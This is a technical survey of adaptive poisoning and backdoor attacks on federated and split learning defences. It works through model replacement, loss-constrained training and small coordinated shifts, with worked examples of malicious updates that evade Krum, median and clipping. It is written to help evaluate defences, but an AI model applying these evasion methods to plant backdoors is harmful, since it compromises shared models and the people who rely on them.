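# Adaptive attacks on defences in collaborative learning: how they are built and what surviving them shows

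## How collaborative learning works, and what makes an adversary adaptive

Collaborative learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model while each keeps its own data. A hospital with few lung-cancer scans can join other hospitals to train a detector on everyone's scans without any scan leaving the hospital that took it. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give this example in *Robust and Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning*, along with Google's phone keyboard, which learns to predict the next word from what its users type. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) report in *Decoding FL Defenses* that Apple's Siri and WeBank, a bank that models credit risk, also rely on collaborative learning.

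Any participant in collaborative learning can send contributions that make the shared model worse or plant a hidden behaviour in it. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences and broken many of them with *adaptive* attacks, which are designed around the defence they target. Short of a mathematical proof, the best evidence for a defence is that it survives a good adaptive attack.

### One round of federated learning

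In federated learning, the commonest form, each participant (a *client*) trains its own copy of the model and a central server combines the results. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced it with phones in mind. At the start of round $t$ the server picks some clients at random and sends them the current global model, which is a long list of numbers, the parameters $w_t$. Client $k$ trains this copy on its own $n_k$ examples for a few passes and arrives at new parameters $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then takes a weighted average:

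$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples the participating clients hold in total, so a client with twice the data has twice the weight. McMahan and colleagues call this procedure federated averaging. The result is the same if each client sends only the change it made, $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, and the server adds the weighted average of these changes to the old model. That change is the client's *update*, and nearly all the attacks and defences in this field work on updates.

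The examples on different people's phones do not come from the same distribution, because one person's messages are a poor sample of everybody's. McMahan and colleagues treat such *non-IID* data as the normal case. If the data were *IID* (independent and identically distributed), honest updates would look much alike. With non-IID data they differ from each other, which causes defenders a lot of trouble because a strange-looking update may come from an honest client with unusual data.

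### One step of split learning

Split learning divides the network itself. A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers, and one can cut the stack and run the pieces on different machines. In the simplest version the client runs the first layers and the server runs the rest. But then the server computes the error of each prediction, for which it needs the correct labels, and in medicine a label may be a patient's diagnosis. Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018), in *Split learning for health*, therefore proposed a U-shaped version in which the last layers go back to the client. Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSplit*, a paper that proposes a defence for this arrangement, call the three pieces the head, the backbone and the tail. The client holds the head and the tail, and the server holds the backbone,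 usually the largest piece. One training step runs like this:

1. The client feeds a batch of examples through the head and sends the resulting features to the server.
2. The server runs the features through the backbone and returns the output.
3. The client runs that output through the tail, gets predictions, and computes the loss (the measure of error) against its own labels.
4. The client works out the gradients for the tail, meaning how each parameter should change to lower the loss. It sends the gradient at the cut to the server, which does the same for the backbone and passes a gradient back.
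5. The client uses that gradient to adjust the head.

When a client finishes training, it passes the head and tail to the next client, which continues from there. The clients therefore train one after another, whereas in federated learning they train in parallel. Rieger and colleagues point out that training in sequence makes two clients' contributions hard to compare, since each started from a different model. Each client also has full control of the loss, so a malicious client can replace it with any other.

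### What the server cannot see

Neither arrangement allows the obvious safeguard of checking the training data for tampered examples, because both exist to keep that data away from the server. The server has access only to updates or, in split learning, to the features and gradients that cross the cuts and the changes in its own backbone.

Some systems use *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates and hides each individual one. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) builds on the fact that averaging requires only the sums. This protects privacy but complicates security, because the server cannot compare updates it cannot read. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun, Kairouz and colleagues suggest limiting the size of hidden updates with range proofs, which let a client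 prove that a hidden number lies within set limits. Doing this efficiently was still an open research problem in 2019.

### Kinds of attack, and two measures

One way to sort the attacks is by where the adversary intervenes. In *data poisoning*, the adversary changes a client's training examples, for instance by swapping labels, and the client then trains normally. In *model poisoning*, the adversary takes over the client and alters the training procedure or the update itself. Many attacks do both, and *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classes these separately as hybrid attacks.

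The difference in danger between data poisoning and model poisoning may be smaller than it looks, even though an adversary who poisons the model can send anything and react to what it observes during training. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that if one dishonest user can steer the global model to a target by sending false gradients that converge, the same user can get arbitrarily close to that target with a fabricated dataset. This weakens the argument that false gradients are too unrealistic to worry about. However, the proof covers personalised models with convex losses, which excludes deep networks, so it does not settle the matter for most of the systems that people attack in practice.

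The other distinction concerns the aim. *Untargeted poisoning* makes the model worse in general. A *backdoor* makes it misbehave only when the input contains a trigger that the adversary chose, such as a white square in the corner of a picture. The trigger can also be a natural feature: Sun and colleagues use the example of a model that takes certain green cars for birds and classifies all other cars correctly. An operator will notice a model that has become bad at its job, whereas a backdoor gives no sign until somebody uses the trigger. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, write the backdoor attacker's task as one minimisation with two parts:

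$$\min \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, d} L(x, y) \; + \sum_{(x',y')\,\in\, b} L(x', y')$$

The first sum is the ordinary loss $L$ on clean examples $d$. The second is the loss on triggered examples $b$, which carry the label the adversary wants.

A backdoor's *attack success rate*, which some papers call backdoor accuracy, is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the adversary wants. A careful test counts only inputs that a clean model would have classified differently, because otherwise the rate includes successes the trigger didn't cause. *Main-task accuracy* is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. The success of untargeted poisoning is measured by how far this accuracy falls.

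A backdoor experiment has to report both main-task accuracy and the backdoor's success rate. An attacker who ruins main-task accuracy reveals the attack, and nobody deploys the model. A defender can remove every backdoor by resetting all parameters to random values, as Fenaux and colleagues remark, but this leaves a useless model.

### Filtering, limiting, repairing

Fenaux and colleagues sort the defences into three families. The first looks for outliers among the updates and discards them. The second accepts every update but limits how far any one of them can move the result. The third repairs the model after the updates have gone in, typically by training it a little further on clean data. The server must own that data, which fits poorly with the purpose of federated learning. Fenaux and colleagues allow it 2,000 examples in their main setting, fewer than the average client holds. The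 families overlap, and some defences combine them. Khan and colleagues count the median and the trimmed mean as filters that work on one parameter at a time, though both could equally belong to the second family.

Four rules come up again and again.

*Norm clipping* limits the length of each update. The server fixes a bound $M$ and replaces $\Delta_k$ by

$$\frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\ \lVert \Delta_k \rVert_2 / M)}$$

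so that an update longer than $M$ shrinks to length $M$ and keeps its direction, and shorter ones pass unchanged.

The *coordinate-wise median* treats each parameter separately and takes the middle one of the clients' values. The *trimmed mean* also goes parameter by parameter. It drops the largest and the smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values and averages the rest. Both definitions come from Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. ("Byzantine" is the word in distributed computing for a participant that may behave in any way at all.)

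*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, by Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), presents *Krum*. With $n$ clients, of whom at most $f$ are malicious, Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to the $n - f - 2$ updates nearest to it, then keeps only the update with the lowest score. The sum is limited to near neighbours because otherwise two malicious clients could work together. One would send a vector remote enough to drag the overall average away, and the other would send exactly that average, which would then have the lowest score.

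### One round by hand

Take a model with only two parameters and five clients with equal amounts of data. Four are honest and send the updates A = (1, 2), B = (2, 1), C = (2, 2) and D = (3, 2). Their average is (2, 1.75). The fifth client is malicious and wants the overall average to be (−2, 4), so that the first parameter moves the wrong way. It multiplies its goal by five and subtracts the sum of the honest updates:

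$$5 \cdot (-2,\ 4) - (8,\ 7) = (-18,\ 13)$$

Plain averaging now gives exactly (−2, 4). Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single client that knows the other updates can also set any other weighted sum to any value, provided the weights are non-zero.

We now apply each rule to the same five updates. Norm clipping with $M = 4$ leaves the honest updates unchanged, since the longest, D, has length 3.6. It shrinks the malicious update, which has length 22.2, to (−3.24, 2.34). The trimmed mean with $\beta = 1/5$ removes the largest and smallest values in each coordinate. Krum scores each update by adding the squared distances to its $n - f - 2 = 2$ nearest neighbours. C is at squared distance 1 from each of the other honest updates and scores 2, while A, B and D score 3 each. The malicious update's nearest neighbours are A and C, at squared distances 482 and 521, so it scores 1,003.

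| Rule | Combined update |
|---|---|
| Average of the four honest clients | (2, 1.75) |
| Plain average of all five | (−2, 4) |
| Norm clipping, then average | (0.95, 1.87) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 2) |
| Trimmed mean | (1.67, 2) |
| Krum (selects C) | (2, 2) |

Clipping restores the right direction, but the malicious client still halves the first parameter's progress. The other rules give results close to the honest clients' average.

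The example makes the defences look stronger than they are, because the fifth client did not try to hide. If it knows that the server uses Krum and has a good idea of the honest updates, it can send (1.5, 1.5). That point lies at squared distance 0.5 from A, B and C, and its score is 1, lower than the best honest score of 1.5. Krum therefore selects the malicious update, and the server uses only that update to change the model in that round.

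Krum's guarantee does not rule this out. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a malicious update, if selected, cannot lie far from the honest ones, and that the result still points on average in the direction of the true gradient, but they did not prove that Krum rejects malicious updates. The proof also assumes that honest updates are IID and agree closely. With five clients, one of them malicious, the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient must stay below about 24% of the gradient's length. The four honest updates in the example scatter by roughly a third, so they would not meet this condition. A result that points the right way on average can also still carry a backdoor, which may need only a small change in a direction that barely affects the model's output on ordinary inputs.

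Even the best rule leaves some room. Yin and colleagues showed that, for a well-behaved (strongly convex) class of problems, no algorithm can bring the error below the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the malicious share of the $m$ clients and $n$ is now the number of examples on each. More clients shrink the second term. They do nothing for the first unless the malicious share falls too.

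### The adaptive adversary

A client that sends (−18, 13) differs from one that sends (1.5, 1.5) in what it knows and how it uses that knowledge. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines adaptive adversaries as ones adapted to the specific details of the defence. The paper is about inputs that fool a finished model, but research on collaborative learning now uses the same terms. A defence needs a *threat model*, a statement of what the adversary wants, knows and can do, because otherwise no experiment could refute the claim that the defence works. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning in much the same way, and Khan and colleagues use the same three headings for federated learning.

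The adversary aims either to plant a backdoor or to damage the model in general. Adversaries differ in how many clients they control, and in whether they can change only those clients' data or also their loss function and the updates they send. In U-shaped split learning, the adversary also controls the model's head and tail.

Papers differ most in what they assume the adversary knows. In the backdoor attack presented in *POLAR* (2025), the adversary controls fewer than 10% of the clients and sees the global model each round, but does not know how the server has set up its defence. The adversary in *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) knows the aggregation rule and the defence and can simulate them, but cannot see honest clients' data or updates. *BackDFL* (2026) is a benchmark for networks without a server, where clients exchange updates with their neighbours. Its adversary controls 15%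 of the clients by default and knows the aggregation rules and their settings, but not who is connected to whom. The *full-information adversary* of Fenaux and colleagues has the most knowledge, since it knows the rule and its parameters and reads every honest update of the round before sending its own. Blanchard and colleagues had already assumed malicious workers with this much knowledge in 2017, before the term was introduced.

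Assuming that the adversary is unaware of the defence strengthens the result of a paper that proposes an attack, because the attack works without that knowledge. The same assumption weakens the result of a paper that proposes a defence, and Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing a defence that way. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about its design is public. A defender may keep a secret if it is easy to replace and impossible to work out from the system's behaviour, as an encryption key is. Random numbers drawn afresh each time qualify, but the choice of Krum over the median does not, because the defender cannot change it every time it leaks.

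A server could ignore every update longer than $M$, but an adversary who knows $M$ will never send one. Excluding long updates therefore gives the server no advantage over clipping them to length $M$, so Sun and colleagues analyse the defence as if it were clipping.

A defence that holds against a well-informed adversary should also hold against a less informed one. Fenaux and colleagues use this argument to justify their extreme assumptions, comparing it to the design of ciphers. But a defence that fails only against an adversary who reads every honest update in advance may still be good enough where clients send their updates over private channels.

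### Why defenders assume an honest majority

Almost every defence assumes that malicious clients are a minority. Suppose that half the clients report +1 and the other half −1. The server receives the same numbers whether the first half is honest or the second, so any rule gives the same answer in both cases and must fail in one of them. Farhadkhani and colleagues use this kind of argument to prove that no guarantee is possible once half the users are malicious. Some rules need more than a bare majority of honest clients. Krum requires $2f + 2 < n$, where $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, so it tolerates one malicious client out of five, where a bare honest majority would allow two, and eight out of twenty instead of nine.

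The assumption is hard to guarantee. The server picks clients at random, so malicious clients who are a minority overall can by chance be a majority in a small round. On an open platform, one person may also run many clients. Farhadkhani and colleagues cite Facebook's report that it removed around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019. They also raise the ethical concern that in a task such as content moderation, where honest people disagree about the right answer, a rule that discards outliers also discards minority views.

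## 2017 to 2019: putting the defence's score into the attacker's training loss

In 2017, the *Brief Announcement* by Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues presented Krum as the first rule for stochastic gradient descent that provably tolerates Byzantine (arbitrarily faulty or malicious) participants. Stochastic gradient descent is the usual way of training a neural network, in many small, noisy steps. Within two years, two groups of researchers had got malicious updates past Krum, using attackers who knew far less than the proof allows them to know.

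### What Krum's proof covers

Let $g$ be the true gradient, and suppose that each honest worker reports $g$ plus independent random noise of typical length $s$. Blanchard and colleagues proved their guarantee, that Krum's output points the right way on average, for $2f + 2 < n$ and

$$\eta\, s < \lVert g \rVert, \qquad \text{where} \quad \eta^2 = 2\left(n - f + \frac{f(n-f-2) + f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)$$

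More exactly, the expected output lies within a distance $\eta s$ of $g$. The condition gets harder to meet as the group grows. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, $\eta$ is about 36, so the noise must stay below 3% of the gradient's length, compared with 24% in the five-client example. Honest clients can reduce the noise by computing each gradient on more examples, but halving it takes four times as many.

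The condition also eventually fails during training, because $g$ shrinks towards zero as the model improves but the noise does not. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence theorem brings the model only to a region where the loss is "almost flat", and that malicious workers can use the noise there to bias Krum's choice. With non-IID data, the proof does not apply even in the first round.

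Even where the guarantee holds, it is about convergence. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the conference version of the paper, lists software bugs, network delays and biased local data as causes of failure alongside attackers. Someone worried about bugs wants to know whether training will still arrive at a good model, but a guarantee that it will doesn't rule out a backdoor, because a backdoor attacker also wants training to arrive at a good model.

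*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) later proved a slightly altered Krum robust, requiring only $f < n/2$. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) tightened the bounds for Krum and gave the first robustness proof for MultiKrum, which averages several of the best-scoring updates and usually works better in practice. Like the original guarantee, these results only limit how far the output can be from the honest updates.

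### Model replacement

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) starts with plain averaging. An attacker who only trains on backdoored examples and submits the result achieves little, because honest updates dilute the submission and later rounds erase its effect. The paper shows how to undo the dilution.

Suppose $m$ clients with equal weights take part in a round. The global model is $w_t$, and the attacker has trained a backdoored model $X$ that it wants everybody to receive. The server computes

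$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \Delta_k$$

Let the attacker be client $m$. Setting $w_{t+1} = X$ and solving for the attacker's update gives

$$\Delta_m = m\,(X - w_t) - \sum_{k=1}^{m-1} \Delta_k \;\approx\; m\,(X - w_t)$$

The malicious client in the five-client example calculated this sum exactly, which required knowing the honest updates. The approximation on the right doesn't require them. Late in training, honest updates mostly reflect the quirks of each client's own data, so they point in different directions and roughly cancel. The attacker can therefore ignore them and multiply its own change by $m$. If ten clients take part and the attacker wants a parameter to rise by 0.2, it sends 2.0, which the server divides by ten.

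If the server weights clients by the amount of data they hold, the factor is the total number of examples in the round divided by the number the attacker holds (*Attack of the Tails*, 2020). An attacker who doesn't know the exact factor can use a rough estimate. In one of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, a factor of 100 replaced the model completely. Smaller factors still gave a high attack success rate, and larger ones did not damage main-task accuracy.

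They tested the attack on image classification and next-word prediction, using natural features of the input as triggers in both. The image task used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, divided unevenly among 100 clients, ten of whom took part in each round. The backdoor made the model classify cars of a certain colour as birds. The next-word task treated 83,293 Reddit users as clients, with 100 in each round, and the backdoor made the model complete a phrase such as "pasta from Astoria is" with the word "delicious".

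A single malicious client, selected in a single round, immediately raised the success rate to almost 100%. Honest training then weakened the backdoor over many rounds. Attackers who held 1% of the clients in the image task, or 0.1% in the word task, could renew it and keep the success rate close to 100%. In the word task, eight malicious clients among 80,000 were enough for a 50% success rate. The number needed with data poisoning alone is less clear. The 2018 version of the paper gives 4,000, and the introduction of the 2019 version gives 400, which is still fifty times as many.

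The conditions favoured the attacker in some ways. It attacked when the global model had almost converged. Backdoors inserted in the earliest rounds disappeared quickly, because honest updates are still large then and overwrite them. In the 2018 image experiments, each malicious client also trained on 20,000 images, while each honest client trained on 500. But an attacker on a real platform can also choose when to attack and collect extra data.

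### Training the model to look normal

Multiplying an update by ten or a hundred makes it very long, and a server that inspects individual updates will notice. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore put the server's test into the attacker's own training. The malicious client minimises

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{anomaly}}$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ measures the model's errors on ordinary and triggered examples together. $L_{\text{anomaly}}$ measures whatever the defence measures, such as the submitted model's distance from the global model. If the defence measures the angle between the two models, the attacker uses one minus the cosine of that angle. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of $L_{\text{task}}$ relative to $L_{\text{anomaly}}$. Training with such a penalty for looking suspicious is called *loss-constrained training*.

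In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' paper, *constrain-and-scale* means training with the combined loss above and then scaling up the result. In *train-and-scale*, the attacker trains the backdoored model without the anomaly term, then multiplies its update by $S / \lVert X - w_t \rVert$ so that its length is $S$, the greatest the defence will accept. *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Krauß, König and colleagues, 2024) swaps the two names.

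Train-and-scale is enough against a server that checks only length, even if $S$ is secret. The attacker can find $S$ by having one client send longer and longer updates until the server bans it. It can also estimate $S$ by training a few honest models and measuring their updates, since the server has to set $S$ near the top of the honest range to accept most honest updates. An attacker with several clients in the round can also split the malicious change among them, so that each sends a shorter update.

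The length of the update also depends on which backdoor the attacker chooses. With a fixed scaling factor of 80, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed an update of length 53.3 to teach the model "pasta from Astoria is delicious". Replacing "is" with the rarer word "tastes" cut the length to 26.7, while replacing "delicious" with "palatable" raised it to 89.5. A length limit of 40 would stop two of these backdoors but not the one with "tastes", so an evaluator who tests only a phrase that needs a long update will overrate the defence.

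Against a defence that measures the angle to the global model, constrain-and-scale gave a higher success rate than train-and-scale for the same degree of similarity. Against one that groups updates by similarity and discards outliers, splitting the attack among several clients worked. Five malicious clients among 100 sent updates that looked like everyone else's and still reached a success rate of 50%. Checking the accuracy of each submitted model did not work for images. Bagdasaryan and colleagues followed 100 rounds of training, starting from a global model with 91% accuracy, and found that 28 of the 100 clients submitted at least one model with 10% accuracy, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. These clients' data were too unbalanced, and a server that rejected such models would lose much of what it needs to learn.

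Krum was easier to attack than averaging. It picks one update and uses it whole, so the attacker doesn't need to scale its update to offset dilution. The attacker trains a backdoored model that stays very close to the global model and submits it from every client it controls. Honest updates scatter widely around the global model, so Krum selects the attacker's update for the same reason it selected (1.5, 1.5) in the five-client example. In a test with 1,000 clients in one round, Krum chose the attacker's model with high probability even when the attacker controlled a tiny fraction of the clients.

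The experiment lies outside the theorem's conditions, so the result does not contradict it. With 1,000 clients, ten of them malicious, the noise would have to stay below about 2% of the gradient's length, and the word-prediction data were also non-IID. But federated learning normally involves a nearly finished model and clients with different data, so the theorem offers little protection where people would want to use it.

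The coordinate-wise median did better. Bagdasaryan and colleagues accept that it protects against model replacement but object that it makes the model less accurate. With no attacker present, word-prediction accuracy fell from 19.3% under averaging to 16.2% under a median-based rule.

### One malicious client and two checks

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) independently developed a similar method in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, with a weaker attacker. The attacker controls one of ten clients, and the data are IID, which makes an odd update easier to spot. Its aim is also narrower than a backdoor's. In the main experiment, it tries to make the model classify one particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker. The pictures come from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes and shoes.

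Adding 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal to the malicious client's data had no effect on the global model. The attack worked with *boosting*, in which the client computes an update that lowers the error on the sandal alone and multiplies it by ten, the number of clients. After three rounds the global model classified the sandal as a sneaker with high confidence, and it still learned to classify other pictures well.

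A server that looked would have caught this attack in every round, and Bhagoji and colleagues defined two ways of looking. In the accuracy check, the server adds one client's update to the global model and compares the result with the model that the other clients' updates produce. They set the tolerance at ten percentage points. In the distance check, the server compares how far an update lies from the others with how far honest updates lie from each other. To pass both, the malicious client minimises

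$$\lambda\, L_{\text{target}} + L_{\text{train}} + \rho\, \lVert \Delta - \bar{\Delta}_{t-1} \rVert_2$$

Here $L_{\text{target}}$ is the error on the sandal, measured against the attacker's chosen label, and $\lambda$ is the boost. $L_{\text{train}}$ is the ordinary error on the client's own data, which keeps the model accurate. The last term keeps the update $\Delta$ near $\bar{\Delta}_{t-1}$, the other clients' average from the previous round. The attacker cannot see the current updates, but it can work out the previous average from the change in the global model. With this loss, the attacker passed the accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds.

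Bhagoji and colleagues then replaced the single summed loss with *alternating minimisation*. The client takes a step that lowers the error on the sandal, boosts the result, takes ten steps that lower only the two stealth terms, and repeats. It can therefore take more steps towards whichever aim is harder. These updates passed the accuracy check, and throughout training their distances from the honest updates overlapped with the distances among honest ones. The attack worked more slowly than simple boosting. In round three the global model's confidence in the wrong answer was 0.34, compared with 0.93 for simple boosting. Confidence rose to 0.89 when the attacker also assumed that the other clients' updates would be the same as in the previous round and trained from that predicted starting point.

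They then replaced averaging with Krum and with the coordinate-wise median:

| Rule | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | Boosting by 2 | Krum chose the malicious update in 34 of 40 rounds, and main-task accuracy collapsed |
| Krum | Alternating minimisation, boost of 2 | Krum chose it in 26 of 40 rounds; the attack succeeded and main-task accuracy stayed good |
| Median | Targeted training without boosting | Confidence near 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds, with good main-task accuracy |
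| Median | Alternating minimisation | The attack failed |

Alternating minimisation, the more sophisticated attack, beat Krum but failed against the median, where a simpler attack succeeded. An evaluator who had tried only alternating minimisation would have reported that the median was robust. Because an attack that works well against one defence can do poorly against another, evaluators have to fit the attack to the rule they are testing.

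The Krum result extends Bagdasaryan and colleagues' finding, because Krum chose the malicious update most of the time even though the data were IID. The experiments were small, with a three-layer image model and an attacker that mostly wanted a single picture misclassified. With 100 clients, ten of them taking part in each round, the malicious client had less data and missed many rounds. It still got its picture misclassified, but it had more trouble keeping its model accurate enough to pass for an honest client's.

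### The trouble with a fixed α

Loss-constrained training leaves the attacker to choose $\alpha$, and a model with a single parameter $w$ is enough to show why that is awkward. Let the task loss be $(w-1)^2$, so the attacker would like $w = 1$. Let the anomaly loss be $w^2$, so a model looks most normal at $w = 0$. The combined loss is

$$\alpha\,(w-1)^2 + (1-\alpha)\,w^2$$

Its derivative is $2\alpha(w-1) + 2(1-\alpha)w = 2w - 2\alpha$, which is zero at $w = \alpha$. Suppose the defence accepts any $w$ up to 0.3 and the backdoor works once $w$ reaches 0.25.

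| $\alpha$ | Resulting $w$ | Task loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.81 | Accepted, but the backdoor does not work |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.49 | Accepted, and the backdoor works |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Rejected |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | Rejected |

The attacker's best choice is $\alpha = 0.3$, and anything from 0.25 to 0.3 succeeds. The formula gives the answer in this example, but in a network with millions of parameters nobody knows beforehand which $\alpha$ leads to which score. The attacker therefore trains a model, checks its score, changes $\alpha$ and trains again. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that the right value depends on how much honest participants' models vary, which differs between tasks.

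An evaluator who runs the attack only with $\alpha = 0.5$ will see the defence reject it, and one who runs it only with $\alpha = 0.1$ will see a backdoor that doesn't work. Either may wrongly conclude that the defence is robust. They can avoid this mistake by recording why the attack failed, since $\alpha$ was too high if the defence rejected the update and too low if the defence accepted it but the backdoor was weak. Failure is evidence about the defence only when every value in between fails too. That would happen here if the defence accepted $w$ only up to 0.2, because the backdoor needs 0.25.

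Trying a range of values is better than trying one, but the range can miss too. Suppose the defence expresses its score in different units, so that the anomaly loss becomes $100w^2$. The minimum moves to

$$w = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + 100\,(1-\alpha)}$$

and $\alpha = 0.9$ now gives only $w \approx 0.08$. To reach 0.3 the attacker needs $\alpha \approx 0.977$. All nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 fail, although the defence is exactly as weak as before. For the same reason, an $\alpha$ that worked in one paper is no guide to another defence with another score.

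Krauß and colleagues searched over those nine values in their own experiments. They found usable attacks when the defence examined the whole model or a single layer, but not when it examined every layer separately. They point out that the combined loss keeps pulling the model towards $w = 0$ even after the model would pass the defence. The attacker wants the lowest task loss among the models that pass. In the one-parameter example, that is at $w = 0.3$, and stating the goal this way leaves no $\alpha$ to choose.

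The attacks of 2018 are now used mainly as baselines. Rieger and colleagues still used the weighted loss to test SafeSplit in 2025, but other researchers have moved away from it. *A3FL* (2023) argues that holding a poisoned model close to the global one weakens the backdoor, and its attack optimises the trigger instead. Krauß and colleagues replaced the fixed $\alpha$ with AutoAdapt, which treats the defence's limits as constraints and adjusts the penalties during training.

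## 2019 to 2021: keeping poisoned updates as close as honest ones

An attacker can calculate how far its update may stray from the honest ones and move it exactly that far, which avoids having to choose an $\alpha$. Several groups built attacks this way between 2019 and 2021. The permitted distances were large enough to ruin a model because neural networks have so many parameters.

### Small shifts in a million coordinates

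Suppose a model has a million parameters, and honest updates vary independently around their mean by about 0.001 in each. The distance from an honest update to the mean is then

$$\sqrt{10^6 \times 0.001^2} = 1$$

A malicious client takes the mean and adds 0.0005 to every parameter. Its update is then 0.5 from the mean, half as far as an honest one. Checking the parameters one at a time doesn't expose it either, since each is off by just half a standard deviation.

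Krum compares updates with each other, which helps the attacker even more. Two honest updates deviate independently, so their squared distance is 1 + 1 = 2. The squared distance between the malicious update and an honest one is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Krum therefore ranks the malicious update above the honest ones, as it would for any shift below one standard deviation. Colluding clients can use larger shifts by sending identical updates, which are at distance zero from each other. If 12 of 51 clients do this, Krum selects their update for shifts of up to 1.36 standard deviations.

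The shift does damage because it always points the same way. If Krum picked a random honest update in each of 100 rounds, the deviations would mostly cancel, leaving a total distance of about 10. A hundred shifts of 0.5 in the same direction add up to 50, unless honest training pushes the model back.

A test that measures only distance ignores direction. Honest updates vary by just 0.001 along the direction of the shift, while the malicious one deviates by 500 times as much. Given that direction, a server could detect the malicious update immediately, but the attacker chooses the direction, and the server has to find it from a few dozen updates.

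### How large a shift is safe

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) turned this into an attack that needs no knowledge of honest clients' data. The malicious clients first train normally. They use their own results to estimate the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each parameter $j$, then all send $\mu_j + z\sigma_j$.

To choose $z$, Baruch and colleagues considered the median. With $n$ clients, $m$ of them malicious, the attacker needs

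$$s = \left\lfloor \tfrac{n}{2} + 1 \right\rfloor - m$$

honest clients whose values lie even further out than its own. It then has a majority on its side of the honest mean, and its own value becomes the median. If 24 of 50 clients are malicious, $s = 26 - 24 = 2$. Assuming that honest values follow a normal distribution with cumulative function $\Phi$, the February 2019 preprint takes the largest $z$ with

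$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n-s}{n} = \frac{48}{50} = 0.96$$

and arrives at 1.75 standard deviations.

That is too far. The two outlying clients have to come from the 26 honest ones, and on average only one of 26 values lies beyond 1.75 standard deviations. NeurIPS (2019), the conference that accepted the paper, published its reviews, and one reviewer guessed that the intended fraction was

$$\frac{n-m-s}{n-m} = \frac{24}{26} \approx 0.923$$

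which gives $z \approx 1.43$. Later work such as *Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024) uses this version.

The experiments used larger shifts than either formula allows. With 51 clients, 12 of them malicious, $s$ is 14 and the safe shift is 0.60 standard deviations in the preprint's version and 0.36 in the corrected one. Baruch and colleagues shifted parameters by 1.5 standard deviations on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and by 1 on CIFAR-10, arguing from their 50-client example. At these settings the malicious clients could not count on supplying the median, but they still did a lot of damage. On CIFAR-10, with 20% of clients malicious, main-task accuracy fell by 66% of its original value under Krum, by 45% under a trimmed mean and by 52% under Bulyan, a 2018 rule that uses Krum repeatedly to select a set of updates and then takes their trimmed mean. Krum also chose the malicious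 update on MNIST, although a shift of 1.5 is larger than the idealised geometry allows.

Plain averaging did best, with a fall of 28%, because it dilutes the shift. If 24% of clients shift their updates by 1.5 standard deviations, the average moves by 0.36 standard deviations. Plain averaging does not defend against cruder attacks, but replacing it with Krum makes a server more vulnerable to this one.

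An evaluator who takes $z$ from the formula may test a defence against too weak an attack. *FedSECA* (2024) found the formula's value ineffective in an experiment with a few institutional clients. It instead used a shift slightly above one standard deviation, chosen for the damage it did to an undefended model.

For backdoors, Baruch and colleagues started from the α-weighted loss of 2018 but measured each parameter's change in units of $z\sigma_j$. After training, they forced any parameter that had strayed too far back into the range $\mu_j \pm z\sigma_j$. With $z = 0.2$ and a bright square in the corner of the picture as the trigger, the CIFAR-10 results were:

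| Rule | Main-task accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Krum | 52.5% | 95.1% |
| Bulyan | 51.9% | 84.3% |

Without an attack, the model reached 59.6% accuracy. Baruch and colleagues considered the drop caused by the attack small enough to go unnoticed on a new task, but under Krum accuracy fell by more than seven points, which might well make an experienced operator suspicious.

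Another reviewer asked whether the paper had merely shown that defences fail outside their assumptions. The objection has some merit. Krum's theorem requires honest updates to agree closely, and even then it allows an error larger than the shifts used here. The preprint says that the attack gets past "all existing defenses", but the abstract of the published *A Little Is Enough* says this depends on high variance between clients. The NeurIPS reviewers also noted in their summary of the discussion that some of the defences might still be robust in their original setting. The attack still gives defenders a practical reason to measure how much honest updates vary before relying on a rule that assumes they vary very little.

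### Training inside a ball

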